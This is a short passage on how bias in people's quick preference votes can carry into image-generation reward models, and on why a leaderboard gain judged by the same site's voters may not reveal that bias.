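People's votes are biased too, and preference models probably learned some of their biases from those votes, including the taste for vivid colour. Quick votes may make this worse. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024) reports two million votes, with sessions of up to three preference questions taking 12.5 seconds on average. The study used questions with obvious answers to catch inattentive voters, but an attentive person can still miss a sixth finger in a few seconds. Specific questions, such as whether the hands look right or the colours look natural, direct voters' attention to the failures that over-optimisation tends to cause.

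The choice of voters matters for the same reason. Ban and colleagues' finished version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points higher than the base model on Arena's leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 60% of blind comparisons. These were new votes on new images, so they are strong evidence that Arena's users prefer the result. But the preference model was trained on earlier votes from the same site. If Arena's users like a style that other people find garish, both the reward and the final test would favour that style, and only votes from people elsewhere could reveal the bias.
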